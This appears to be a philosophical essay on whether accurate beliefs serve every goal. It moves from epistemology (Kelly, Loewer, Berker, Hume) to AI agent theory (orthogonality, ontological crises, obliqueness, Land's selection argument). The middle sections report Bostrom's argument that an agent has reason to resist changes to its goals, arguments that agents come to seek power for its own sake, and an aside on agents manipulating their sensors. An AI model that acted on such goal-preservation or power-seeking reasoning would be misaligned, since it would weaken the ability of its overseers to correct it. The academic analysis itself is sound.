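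Practical goals, such as staying healthy and employed, don't explain it either, and they raise a further problem. Worsnip imagines getting good evidence that he may soon lose his job. Believing this would prompt him to look for another job, but it would also trigger his anxiety disorder. If practical goals supply all reasons for belief, he has a reason to believe that his job is at risk and a reason of exactly the same kind not to, even though his anxiety has no bearing on whether he will lose the job.

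Some instrumentalists argue that because following the evidence usually serves our goals, we should make it a rule and follow it every time. Worsnip replies that if only our goals matter, a rule's general success gives us no reason to keep it when breaking it would clearly serve those goals better. Others say that Max has only a hypothetical reason to believe his colleague, meaning that he would have a real reason if he wanted the truth about the finale. Worsnip considers this perhaps the best version of instrumentalism. But one could equally define "counter-epistemic" reasons as the reasons we would have if we wanted to believe falsehoods. Nobody thinks we are at fault for ignoring those, so the instrumentalist still has to explain why ignoring evidence is a fault.

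Worsnip himself thinks that evidence makes a belief fitting, in the way that danger makes fear fitting. Suppose a tiger is about to pounce and can smell fear, so being afraid makes an attack more likely. Fear would then be harmful, but the tiger's teeth would still be a good reason for it. Instrumentalists may find "fittingness" mysterious, but Worsnip answers that their own basic principle, that we have strong reason to believe whatever would further our goals, is no easier to explain. This is a fair reply, though it leaves both sides with a principle they can't derive from anything deeper.

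### Many goals at once

Willoughby thinks instrumentalists went wrong by looking for one goal that following the evidence always serves. He compares following the evidence to staying healthy. A person who has never cared about health for its own sake still has reasons to exercise, because health helps with a career, a marriage or a game of basketball. These reasons persist as the person's plans change. He calls health an "embedded" goal, one that promotes many others. People can have embedded goals without knowing it. A child playing chess for the first time has a reason to castle, even before anyone has explained castling.

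He argues that following the evidence is useful in several ways. Accurate beliefs help with almost everything we do, from finding food to judging whether flattering the boss will work. A fact that seems useless today may matter later, as when a quiz show offers a million dollars for naming Delaware's state beverage. Practice on unimportant questions keeps us able to weigh evidence when the stakes are high. Other people also distrust or patronise anyone who denies obvious facts. So believing his colleague would serve some of Max's goals, since refusing would make the colleague feel distrusted.

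A critic can respond by imagining a Max whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no reason to believe the colleague. He thinks most philosophers disagree because "follow the evidence" is such a reliable rule for real people that we apply it to imaginary beings for whom it doesn't hold.

That is plausible for a being with a single desire, but the account of the ordinary Max is less convincing. If his reason came from the colleague's feelings, it would be stronger when the colleague was touchier, and Max could satisfy it with a polite nod. But the colleague's touchiness and Max's nod have nothing to do with whether the character died. Willoughby explains well why people care about following evidence in general, but not why this piece of evidence supports this belief.

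Willoughby's argument requires accurate beliefs to help most people with most of their goals, and to keep helping as those goals change. This is weaker than the slogan that accurate beliefs serve any goal, and Willoughby says outright that following the evidence is not useful "always and everywhere". The social benefits of following the evidence also depend on accurate beliefs being widely useful. Max could earn trust with beliefs that were no use to him, but people trust those who follow the evidence largely because their reports are useful to others. If Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno were right that scientific knowledge serves only the goal of managing things, someone with very different goals would have weaker reasons to seek it.

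Willoughby's other example of an embedded goal is gathering resources, which almost any creature with goals needs to do. Resources are a form of power, and on this account accurate beliefs matter for the same reason resources do. An instrumentalist who holds this view should therefore accept that seeking truth is one way of seeking power, though not necessarily power over people.

### Stich's challenge and Loewer's sums

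The philosopher Stephen Stich denied even that true beliefs are especially useful. Loewer (1993) reports and answers Stich's argument in *The Value of Truth*. The argument includes the story of Harry, a traveller who misses his eight o'clock flight because he believes it leaves at nine. The plane crashes, so his false belief saves his life.

Stich added that we could seek countless other properties in our beliefs instead of truth. For instance, we could define "swapped truth" as a property that true beliefs have and false ones lack, except that the false belief about Harry's departure time has it and the true one doesn't. Harry would have been better off seeking swapped truth. Stich also argued that truth, as a relation between thoughts and things, is probably complicated and partly shaped by our habits of interpretation, so it would be surprising if it were the one property always worth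 having. Loewer replied that money is valuable even though it isn't a natural kind either and also depends on people's attitudes.

His main answer is that we should judge a way of forming beliefs as we judge a bet, by its prospects when we choose it. He supposes that Harry knows his flight leaves at either eight or nine, and that he must leave home an hour before it. Harry assigns these probabilities and values:

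| | Flight at 8, which crashes | Flight at 8, no crash | Flight at 9, the 8 o'clock crashes | Flight at 9, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Value of leaving home at 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of leaving home at 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

If Harry doesn't check the time, his best choice is to leave at seven, with an expected value of 9.9. If he checks and believes the truth, he leaves at seven for an eight o'clock flight, which is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and at eight for a nine o'clock flight, which is worth 11. The two flight times are equally likely, so the average is 10.4. If he checks but forms the swapped belief, he misses an eight o'clock flight, which is worth 8, or arrives an hour early for a nine o'clock one, which is worth 10. The average is 9.0. Seeking the truth is therefore the best policy, although it would have killed him on the day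 of the crash.

Harry would do still better with whichever belief leads to the best outcome, true or false. But he would have to know about the crash to aim for that, and then he wouldn't need a false belief. Loewer also notes that someone who realises a method is giving them false beliefs will drop them, so nobody can knowingly follow the swapped policy for long.

This answers Stich's claim that seeking truth is not a rational policy, within limits that Loewer states. The calculation covers only beliefs that bear on a decision. The result would reverse if checking were burdensome enough or the false belief brought a large enough reward. The calculation also uses Harry's own probabilities. If the eight o'clock flight was in fact very likely to crash, finding out the time was a bad bet whatever he thought. Loewer argues from experience that such cases are rare, since people who look at accurate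 timetables catch more trains and doctors who run tests get better results. None of this answers Kelly's objection, because none of Max's decisions depends on how the series ends.

### One false belief for many true ones

A person could also value truth for its own sake and try to have as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that this aim gives the wrong account of what we ought to believe. His argument covers more than Kelly's because it also applies to theories that assess everyone's beliefs by their contribution to truth, including the beliefs of people who don't want the truth.

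Berker imagines an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and who lies too badly to fake belief. One false belief would win the grant, which would let the scientist discover many truths and correct many errors. Yet a belief in God formed for this reason would not be justified. Worsnip raises the same problem for instrumentalism by imagining an angel who offers perfect knowledge of everything else to anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5. It may make sense to accept the offer, but the belief would still be irrational.

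Berker compares the mistake to one that critics find in utilitarian ethics, which may seem to oblige a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Some people accept such trades between persons in some cases, but Berker thinks trades between propositions are never acceptable, because the evidence for a proposition doesn't depend on how believing it would affect our other beliefs.

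The philosopher Richard Foley suggested a way out, which is to define the goal as having true beliefs now, so that the scientist's future discoveries don't count. Berker replies with a case in which the gains are immediate. A person believes three propositions, then learns that exactly one of them is false and can't tell which. Giving up all three loses two true beliefs and removes one false one, so someone who counts truths and falsehoods equally should go on believing all three. Berker thinks that continuing to believe them is plainly unjustified. Giving falsehoods more than twice the weight of truths only postpones the problem, he says, because we can add more propositions.

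This second case is weaker than it looks. Suppose there are n propositions, exactly one of them false, and a false belief is b times as bad as a true one is good. Believing them all is worthwhile when n − 1 is greater than b. Each proposition has a probability of (n − 1)/n of being true, so believing any one of them on its own is a good bet under the same condition, and the person isn't sacrificing one belief for the sake of another. The problem with the three-proposition case seems to be that a two-in-three chance is too low for belief. With a hundred propositions, each would be 99 per cent likely, and it is much less clear that the person should give them all up.

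Wrenn, in *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, makes a similar point about a thousand medical tests that are each 99 per cent reliable. We believe each result even though we are nearly certain that at least one is wrong. In the grant case, he judges a belief by the process that produced it and ignores its later effects. The scientist's new belief may be justified if she reached it by honestly reconsidering the arguments. It isn't justified if she attended a megachurch and listened to Christian pop because she knew that repetition would win her over, even if she goes on to make many discoveries in chemistry.

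Wrenn then considers a process that is reliable only on average. Whenever Debbie wonders whether a number is prime, she forms the belief that it isn't, along with 99 true beliefs about other numbers. The process is at least 99 per cent accurate, but it is useless for answering her question. Wrenn proposes measuring a process's reliability only over the questions it is meant to answer.

His theory gives much better verdicts than simple counting, but it does so by disregarding some of the truth that a belief would bring. A person who just wanted as much truth as possible would have no reason to disregard it. Wrenn's explanation is that deciding what is so differs from deciding what to do, and the consequences of believing something matter only to the second. This is most of what Kelly and Worsnip wanted to establish.

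### Whether purpose comes before truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Why Truth?* identifies three motives for seeking truth. Someone who seeks truth out of duty will look into the questions they think most important, and may scold others for not doing so. Yudkowsky distrusts this motive because people who reach a wrong answer can insist that they followed the proper procedure. Someone who wants truth because it is useful will prioritize questions by how much the answers might change their choices. A curious person will pursue whichever questions intrigue them most.

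Yudkowsky calls curiosity the most fundamental of the three motives for seeking truth, but he admits that people can satisfy it without checking their answers very carefully. For most of history, they satisfied it with campfire tales of gods and heroes. By contrast, the designers of an aeroplane know they have made a mistake if it falls out of the sky. He says science became possible when people noticed that some ways of thinking produced beliefs that "let us manipulate the world". This partly supports the critics, because it means we came to trust those ways of thinking in large part because they gave us control. But a curious person can use an aeroplane to test a theory without caring about flying anywhere.

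Gordon Worley, who defines truth as the prediction of experience, argues that even our criterion for truth depends on a purpose. To know anything, we need a criterion for telling truth from falsehood, but to know that the criterion is right, we would already have to know something. So we can't choose the criterion because we know it is true, and must choose it because it serves some purpose. Worley concludes that truth has no special claim on us, and that a compelling story may sometimes be a better guide to creating the world we want.

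Kaj Sotala, another contributor to the forum, reached a similar conclusion from a theory of the brain. In this theory, the brain strengthens patterns of thought that have brought rewards, so we end up with the beliefs that have seemed useful. Sotala said this meant that epistemic and instrumental rationality had been the same all along. His examples include choosing between metric and imperial units, and using Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate but harder to apply.

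In these examples, people choose the most useful of several descriptions that are already accurate, or accurate enough for the task. A captain may prefer to measure the depth of water in feet, but his ship will still run aground if the figure is wrong. The argument about the brain has a different flaw. Rewards may have built a brain that weighs evidence, but that doesn't make weighing evidence the same activity as seeking rewards. One critic said that the same reasoning would make jumbo jets and sheets of aluminium the same thing.

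Another participant objected to Worley that we can't know what is useful without knowing about the world. For example, to decide whether an inspiring story about his luck would serve him better than the tide table, a fisherman needs true beliefs about what each would lead him to do and what would happen then. Worley granted that truth is often so important to any purpose that it dominates our concerns.

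The objection doesn't supply the criterion that Worley says we lack. But even if we can't justify a starting point, we didn't necessarily choose it for a purpose. The fisherman, for example, trusted his eyes long before he could have asked what purpose that served.

### Nietzsche and Williams on valuing truth

Friedrich Nietzsche opened *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) by asking what in us wants truth, and "why not rather untruth?" He thought the falseness of a judgement was no objection to it, and that we should ask how far the judgement preserves and advances life.

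In a passage he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, Nietzsche considered whether people want truth out of prudence, because being deceived is harmful. He answered that untruth is constantly useful too, so a calculation of benefits could never have produced the conviction that truth matters more than anything else. He concluded that this conviction must be moral, a resolve not to deceive anyone, including oneself. He traced it to Plato and Christianity, which had treated truth as divine, and suspected that scientists still held this faith after giving up the religion.

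Nietzsche agrees with Kelly that usefulness can't support an unconditional demand, but they mean different demands. Nietzsche criticizes the will to pursue truth whatever the consequences. Kelly's principle requires only that we believe what our evidence supports, and a person can follow it while leaving most questions uninvestigated.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Nietzsche in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information, because someone up a tree can see what people on the ground can't. They need the virtues of Accuracy, which is taking care to get one's beliefs right, and Sincerity, which is saying what one believes.

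If the members of a group value honesty and careful checking only because they are useful, each has a reason to lie when lying benefits them, and to check less carefully when someone else will suffer for it. The others know this and stop relying on what they hear, so the information they share becomes much less useful. Truthfulness can be useful to the group only if enough people value it for its own sake.

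Williams denied that this is advice to believe in a convenient fiction. He argued that a value can be genuine even if we can explain what it does for us, provided that people can make sense of it in terms of other things they care about. For example, lying to someone is a way of taking power over them, and most people can see why they would not want to treat a friend like that. His argument is most convincing about Sincerity, since a solitary inquirer has nobody to cheat. The inquirer's own wish for a particular answer can still undermine Accuracy.

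### What a truth-seeker would accept in exchange

These views differ on what someone should do when offered a reward for believing a falsehood. Suppose a hydrographer has measured two metres of water over the harbour bar. An admiralty offers her command of the port if she comes to believe there are three metres, and she knows a hypnotist who could make her believe it.

If she values truth only for the control it gives her, she should accept the offer whenever the command is worth more to her than avoiding the accidents her false belief will cause. If she also values truth as an end, she may have reason to refuse. But the admiralty could instead offer her a fleet of survey ships that would bring her thousands of true soundings. If she wants as much truth as possible, she should then visit the hypnotist. Valuing truth as an end gives her a motive besides control, but she still manages her belief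 about the bar for the sake of results.

On Kelly and Worsnip's view, neither offer is evidence about how deep the water is. She might still see the hypnotist, just as she might take a harmful drug for a large enough reward, but her new belief would be unjustified. On Williams's account, she also has a reason to refuse, because other people will rely on what she tells them.

The norm of following the evidence therefore requires her to judge the depth independently of anyone's wish for control. But she may still have measured the bar because the admiralty wanted to bring gunboats over it.

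## Arguments over whether ends stay fixed while the map improves

The fisherman became more confident in his tide table after checking the afternoon tide, but he valued the market and his boat just as he had before. The claim that one accurate map serves any end depends on cases like this. If learning about the sea also changed what people wanted from it, nobody could finish the map first and then decide how to use it.

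A missionary might preach for twenty years to save souls and then, after much reading, come to believe that there are no souls. If she is right, her map of the world is now more accurate, but it no longer contains what she wanted to save.

### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no discovery can give a person an end by itself. He held that we use reason to work out how ideas relate and which causes have which effects, but that neither kind of knowledge moves someone who doesn't already care about the result. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions".

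He added that a passion doesn't represent anything. A belief can be false because it is a copy that may differ from the original, but being angry is more like being thirsty or over five feet tall. He concluded that ends can't conflict with the truth, so even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger makes no error of reason.

Hume allowed that a passion can rest on a mistake. We may want something that doesn't exist, or choose a means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it isn't. In the same way, the missionary's wish to save souls should lapse once she learns that it rests on a mistake. But the man still wants something that tastes good, so he looks for another fruit. If the missionary wanted to save souls for its own sake, she has no such wider wish to guide her. She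 has to rely on her other passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which Hume counted among our original instincts.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the separation of reason and ends to all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A brilliant mind could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

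The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate people directly, because a clever agent might have a desire that outweighs those beliefs or might never form them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well for the other days of the week.

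Bostrom's thesis is that such minds are logically possible, not that they are likely, and he notes that building a mind with a chosen goal might be very hard. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to their own intelligence. Anyone who denies this must think there is a goal that no efficient agent could pursue. They must also think that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail both to design such an agent and to pursue the goal efficiently itself. Armstrong reasonably finds this extraordinary.

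Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a stronger version, in which an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to make than the goal is to achieve. Neither version predicts which minds will come about, or what will happen to an agent's ends as it learns. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. People exist with almost every combination of height and weight, but a growing child still gets heavier. So the thesis supports one kind of portability, in which different agents use the same map for different ends, but it doesn't guarantee that a single agent's ends will survive improvements to its map.

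Bostrom argues separately that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But the missionary could keep her goal unchanged and still not know what to do with it after she stopped believing in souls.

### Goals that lose their place on the map

Doubt alone doesn't cause this problem. Suppose a preaching tour will save ten souls if there are any souls, and that nothing she does affects her goal if there aren't. If her credence that souls exist is p, the tour has an expected value of 10p and staying at home has an expected value of 0. If saving souls is her only end, she should go on tour whether p is 0.9 or 0.01. Her options all tie only when p is exactly zero. If she also values working in a hospital at 3, she should change jobs once p drops below 0.3. In both cases her credence changes and her ends stay fixed,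 as the standard picture requires.

This calculation assumes that her map still includes the question "are there souls?" She may instead replace the map with one that describes people in entirely different terms. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave an example from physics. An agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms aren't fundamental and have no clear boundaries. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things or states that a map includes.

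His solution is to translate the new map into the old one. Let O₀ be the states on the old map and O₁ the states on the new one. The agent's utility function U gives a value to each state in O₀. De Blanc looks for a function φ that matches each new state with one or more old states and gives a probability to each match. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that correspond to it:

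U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a translation in the opposite direction and tests how well each map can reproduce the other's predictions. He translates a new state into old terms, uses the old map to predict what an action will do, then translates that prediction back and compares it with the new map's prediction. He does the same in reverse, and also compares what the agent should expect to see. He measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses the two translations that make the total smallest.

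He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between those two. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other cell was worth 0. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have made the new middle cell worth about half as much as the second, which was not part of the original goal.

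Something similar happens to the missionary. On her old map, living people are repentant or unrepentant and dead people are in heaven or hell, but her new map has only one state for the dead. The states of the living translate easily because people behave the same way on both maps. But "dead" has to correspond to the same mixture of heaven and hell for everyone, so preaching no longer affects the value of what follows death. If she also valued repentance during life, that part of her goal carries over.

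De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large maps. He also considers defining goals by what the agent senses, because its senses stay the same when its map changes. He rejects this because we want agents to change the world, and an agent could learn to manipulate its own sensors. A missionary who wanted only to hear professions of faith would have had no crisis, but she wouldn't have been trying to save anyone.

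Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one person's concept can always be worked out from another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden quantities. Once we know either quantity, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice can always work out her quantity from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if she can work hers out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

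If Alice can determine her quantity from either observation alone, it is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Bob's hidden quantity accounts for all they share. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden quantity, so Alice is guaranteed that his quantity determines hers only if each observation alone does too.

Temperature passes this test. In a gas at equilibrium, the same temperature can be measured from either of two well-separated portions, which otherwise vary independently. So de Blanc's agent could keep its goal when it adopts quantum theory, if its old and new theories roughly agree about the gas. The fate of a soul after death fails the test because the missionary can't observe anything that would indicate it. The theorem is also only about concepts, so it can't show that someone who can translate an old goal will still care about it.

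### Dewey on means that become ends

According to Hume, we become indifferent to an action when we discover that it doesn't bring about what we wanted. But suppose a missionary opens a school so that children can read scripture and be saved. After twenty years, she may well care about the school more than ever, even if she no longer believes it saves them.

John Dewey thought that people commonly form ends by learning what their actions bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives his example of a newborn baby that first cries from hunger without any purpose, and starts to cry in order to get food only after finding that crying brings it. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey argued that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, or they will miss some of its usefulness when they need it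 as a tool.

Dewey also held that we can't judge an end apart from the means of reaching it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down more houses to get more. A follower of Hume can easily reply that the villagers wanted houses all along but failed to consider losing them, and that expected utility theory tells people to count every consequence. On this view, the baby likewise wanted relief from hunger before it knew how to get it.

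It is harder to say that the missionary loved her school all along, since she arrived before there was a school or any pupils. Bostrom accepts that ends can change like this. His example is someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake, despite not particularly liking children now. Hume could accept it too, because he denied only that reason *alone* creates a passion, and the missionary also had twenty years of her pupils' company.

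Dewey's argument undermines the idea that people settle their ends first and then look for a map to serve them, but it doesn't make accurate maps less useful. The missionary's knowledge of the valley's language and paths still helps her when she runs the school for its own sake. Someone who can't predict what she will want in twenty years has more reason to learn things that would help with many ends.

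### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that beliefs and values are separate parts of an agent. *The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) rejects both the strong version of orthogonality and the opposite view, "diagonality", in which all agents come to share the same final goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing every agent to the same ones. She guesses that intelligence and values are about "3 degrees off", which is close to full convergence, but admits that it's unclear what this number measures.

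One of Taylor's arguments starts from ontological crises. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic maps, and we state goals in terms of our maps, so an agent's goals will vary with its intelligence. She finds de Blanc's solution unsatisfying and suspects that any translation will have to distort the new map to fit the old goal. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem answers part of this argument by guaranteeing that goals about things like temperature can be translated, but other kinds of concepts have no such guarantee, which supports part of her case.

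She also argues that we can shift an agent's values into its beliefs without changing what it does. The fisherman from the first section is an example. The first three rows below give his actual credences and values, and the last three give invented ones.

| | Tide table right | Tide table wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Value of crossing | 100 | −900 |
| Value of waiting | 40 | 40 |
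| Invented credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented value of crossing | 196 | −36 |
| Invented value of waiting | 78.4 | 1.6 |

With either set of numbers, the expected value of crossing is 80 and that of waiting is 40. Someone watching the fisherman cross can't tell whether he trusts the table or doesn't mind running aground.

But we can check the credences against how often the tables are right. If half of all second-hand tables are for this port, then about 98 in every 100 that pass the fisherman's test will be the right ones, so the accurate credence is 0.98, not 0.5. The difference matters when he advises a neighbour with a sturdier boat, for whom a safe crossing is worth 100, running aground −100 and waiting 40. At a credence of 0.98 the neighbour should cross, and at 0.5 he should wait. If no fact separated a person's beliefs from their values, the fisherman would have no map to share. The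 example suggests there is such a fact, even when his own choices don't reveal it. Taylor herself thinks this argument is weaker than her argument from limited minds.

That argument starts from the fact that no real agent can calculate expected utilities exactly. Less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, and someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started. A more intelligent agent notices this and changes one of the preferences. Taylor models this process with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market in which computer programs bet on what a theorem prover will find. Some of these statements will never be proved or disproved, so different markets can end up with different probabilities for them, though those probabilities still shift to fit the others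 in the same market. Taylor thinks reflection similarly changes values without determining where they end up.

Bostrom responds to a related argument about inconsistent beliefs by saying that people who never meet a clever bookmaker lose little by leaving the inconsistencies unresolved. Hume would add that reason only finds the conflict, and that some calm desire, such as a wish not to waste money, resolves it. He thought people often mistake calm desires for reason because those desires cause little feeling. This reply preserves Hume's theory of motivation, but accepting it means accepting that a person's ends may change because they thought harder. Some apparent changes of end are discoveries about what an old end involves. A missionary who wants to save everybody and then learns of another inhabited valley needs a new plan but not a new end. Taylor doubts that we can always tell such discoveries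 from real changes of end, and her doubt is reasonable for people whose ends were vague from the start.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that people get through large changes in their picture of the world because their values are loose. A person reacts differently to the new picture when hungry, when rested and when thinking about friends, and gradually merges these reactions. The essay concludes that any mind able to do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. Its account plausibly explains how the missionary copes, but it's weak evidence about all possible minds. An agent could instead translate its goal, as de Blanc proposed, or use a new map for predictions while keeping an old one for judging outcomes.

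If Taylor is right, people with different ends can use the same map, but someone who improves their own map can't assume that it will serve the ends they began with. How serious this is depends on how much values change, and her estimate of three degrees is only a guess.

### Land's argument from selection

The British philosopher Nick Land, whom Taylor credits with inspiring many of her ideas, believes that values change in a particular direction. Land argues that the usual means to any goal, such as resources, security and greater intelligence, are the only final goals that matter in the long run, because evolution has never produced an end except by exaggerating a means. For example, animals that enjoyed eating left more descendants, which now want food for its own sake.

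In 2026, a LessWrong contributor restated the argument as a claim about which minds will win in a competition, while granting that a superintelligent mind devoted to paperclips is possible. Each time a paperclip-maker revised its understanding of physics, it would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip. A rival that simply wanted more intelligence and more options would not have to do this, so over time it should win. The contributor also cited human history, in which drives that evolved for food and status somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

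Suppose, for example, that several mission societies compete for donors, and that some have officials who care about land, money and membership for their own sake. Those societies may well outlast the ones whose officials care only about souls, and may keep growing after nobody in them believes in souls.

The best reply is that an agent can seek knowledge and resources without coming to value them for themselves. Bostrom's example is a mind whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would want more computers, better science and protection from rivals, all for the sake of that goal. A theorem showing that most goals favour keeping options open would explain such behaviour without any change of ends. According to the restatement, competition also tests whether an agent's motives stay stable through many changes to its map. That is possible, but translating a goal into a new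 map might take a tiny amount of resources compared with everything else a powerful agent does.

Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The restatement itself lists monasteries, birth control and people who ruin their lives over chess, which suggests that human ends have diverged more than they have converged. One agent might also win so completely that competition stopped. The writer calls this possibility the real crux and replies that keeping control of everything would take endless thought. But the winner would only need to value that thought as a means.

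If Land's argument succeeded, accurate maps would serve the ends of every surviving agent, but only because those agents had come to want much the same things. They would also seek power for its own sake, which would confirm the critics' charge in a way Francis Bacon did not intend.

### Galatea and the clockwork copy

Another LessWrong contributor argues that goals belong to the map, not the territory. We learn what "apple" means by connecting the word with many experiences, while ideas such as kindness get their meaning from their connections with other ideas. If an agent's ideas develop as it learns, any goal made from them must develop too.

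The contributor illustrates this by retelling the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue came to life as Galatea. In the new version, Pygmalion is an inventor who builds a clockwork woman with a plan for every situation she knows about. A goddess then makes a living copy, Galatea, who has the same knowledge. The two come into conflict, and Galatea can win only by inventing a device that neither of them has heard of. Because the device doesn't exist yet, she can't picture it and has to aim at "whatever would stop the machine", as physicists look for a theory of quantum gravity without knowing what it will be. The clockwork woman can't do this because she can aim only at outcomes already on her map. The contributor concludes that an agent with a goal fixed in this way can't have open-ended intelligence.

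However, the clockwork woman loses because she has a fixed set of plans, and she would lose even if her final goal were very flexible. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals as it learns. A machine that wanted only to protect its workshop could look for "whatever would stop Galatea" as a means to that end, and drop the search once it succeeded.

People need ideas to form a goal, but the goal need not be about those ideas. Suppose someone had offered the missionary, when she still believed in souls, a drug that would convince her that everyone in the valley was already saved. The drug would have made her map show what she wanted, but she would have refused it because it wouldn't have saved anybody.

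The missionary can ask how many souls she saved in twenty years of preaching, and she could learn that the answer is none only by improving her map. If goals belonged entirely to the map, each improvement would replace the old goal with a new one, and it would make no sense to ask whether the better map had helped with the old goal.

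## Proofs about when better information helps every goal

Mathematicians can prove a good deal about what a better map does for an agent whose goals stay fixed. They change the agent's credences, keep its utilities the same, and calculate whether it should expect to do better. Their proofs cover the fisherman and the smuggler, but not the missionary whose goal no longer had a place on her map.

### Working out beliefs and ends from choices

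These calculations need credences and utilities as separate sets of numbers, and someone might doubt that people have both. Jessica Taylor's example of the fisherman strengthens the doubt, because the invented credences led him to the same choice as his real ones. Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, answers the doubt by showing how to work out both sets from a person's preferences between gambles.

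Ramsey first finds an event the person doesn't care about and thinks as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose the fisherman prefers crab to herring, but doesn't mind whether he gets crab on heads and herring on tails or the other way round. His credence in heads must then be 0.5.

Ramsey can now use the coin to measure how much the fisherman values each outcome. The scale needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, so let running aground be worth −900 and a safe crossing 100. Any outcome the fisherman ranks equal to a coin toss between those two is worth −400, the halfway point. An outcome he ranks equal to a toss between that one and a safe crossing is worth −150. Halving the intervals this way enough times gives every outcome a number.

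The last step is to measure his credence that the tide table is right. We look for a sure outcome that he ranks level with crossing the bar. If it is worth 80, then

credence = (80 − (−900)) / (100 − (−900)) = 980 / 1,000 = 0.98

The American statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets it out. Savage starts with the states the world might be in and the outcomes a person cares about. An act is any way of assigning an outcome to each state. If a person's preferences among all these acts obey a few consistency rules, exactly one set of probabilities represents their beliefs. Their utilities are also fixed, except for the choice of zero and unit, and they always prefer the act with the higher expected utility.

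One of Savage's rules is that which event someone would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize. If the fisherman would rather stake a herring on his table than on the coin, he must make the same choice when the prize is a new boat. Savage also gives each outcome the same value in every state. Taylor's invented numbers break this condition because they make a morning at home worth far more if the table is right than if it is wrong.

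Savage therefore excludes Taylor's numbers by assumption. The fisherman's choices can't show that the assumption is correct, since he might enjoy a morning at home more when the table is right. The theorem shows how to separate the beliefs and ends of someone who meets Savage's conditions, but it doesn't show that everyone meets them.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Suppose a gambler is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything the gambler knows. If a probability just states how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, both may be correct, so it isn't obvious why the gambler should use the second when betting.

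I. J. Good, a British statistician, replied in 1967 with a proof that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing.

Suppose high and low water are equally likely when a boat is due to leave. The boat gains 10 by sailing at high water, loses 30 by sailing at low water, and gets 0 by staying in harbour. With no further information, sailing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so the skipper should stay. Now suppose she can first look at table A for free. It is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the water is high or low. The columns below split each act's expected value by what she reads there.

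| | Entry is "high" | Entry is "low" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −11 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 |

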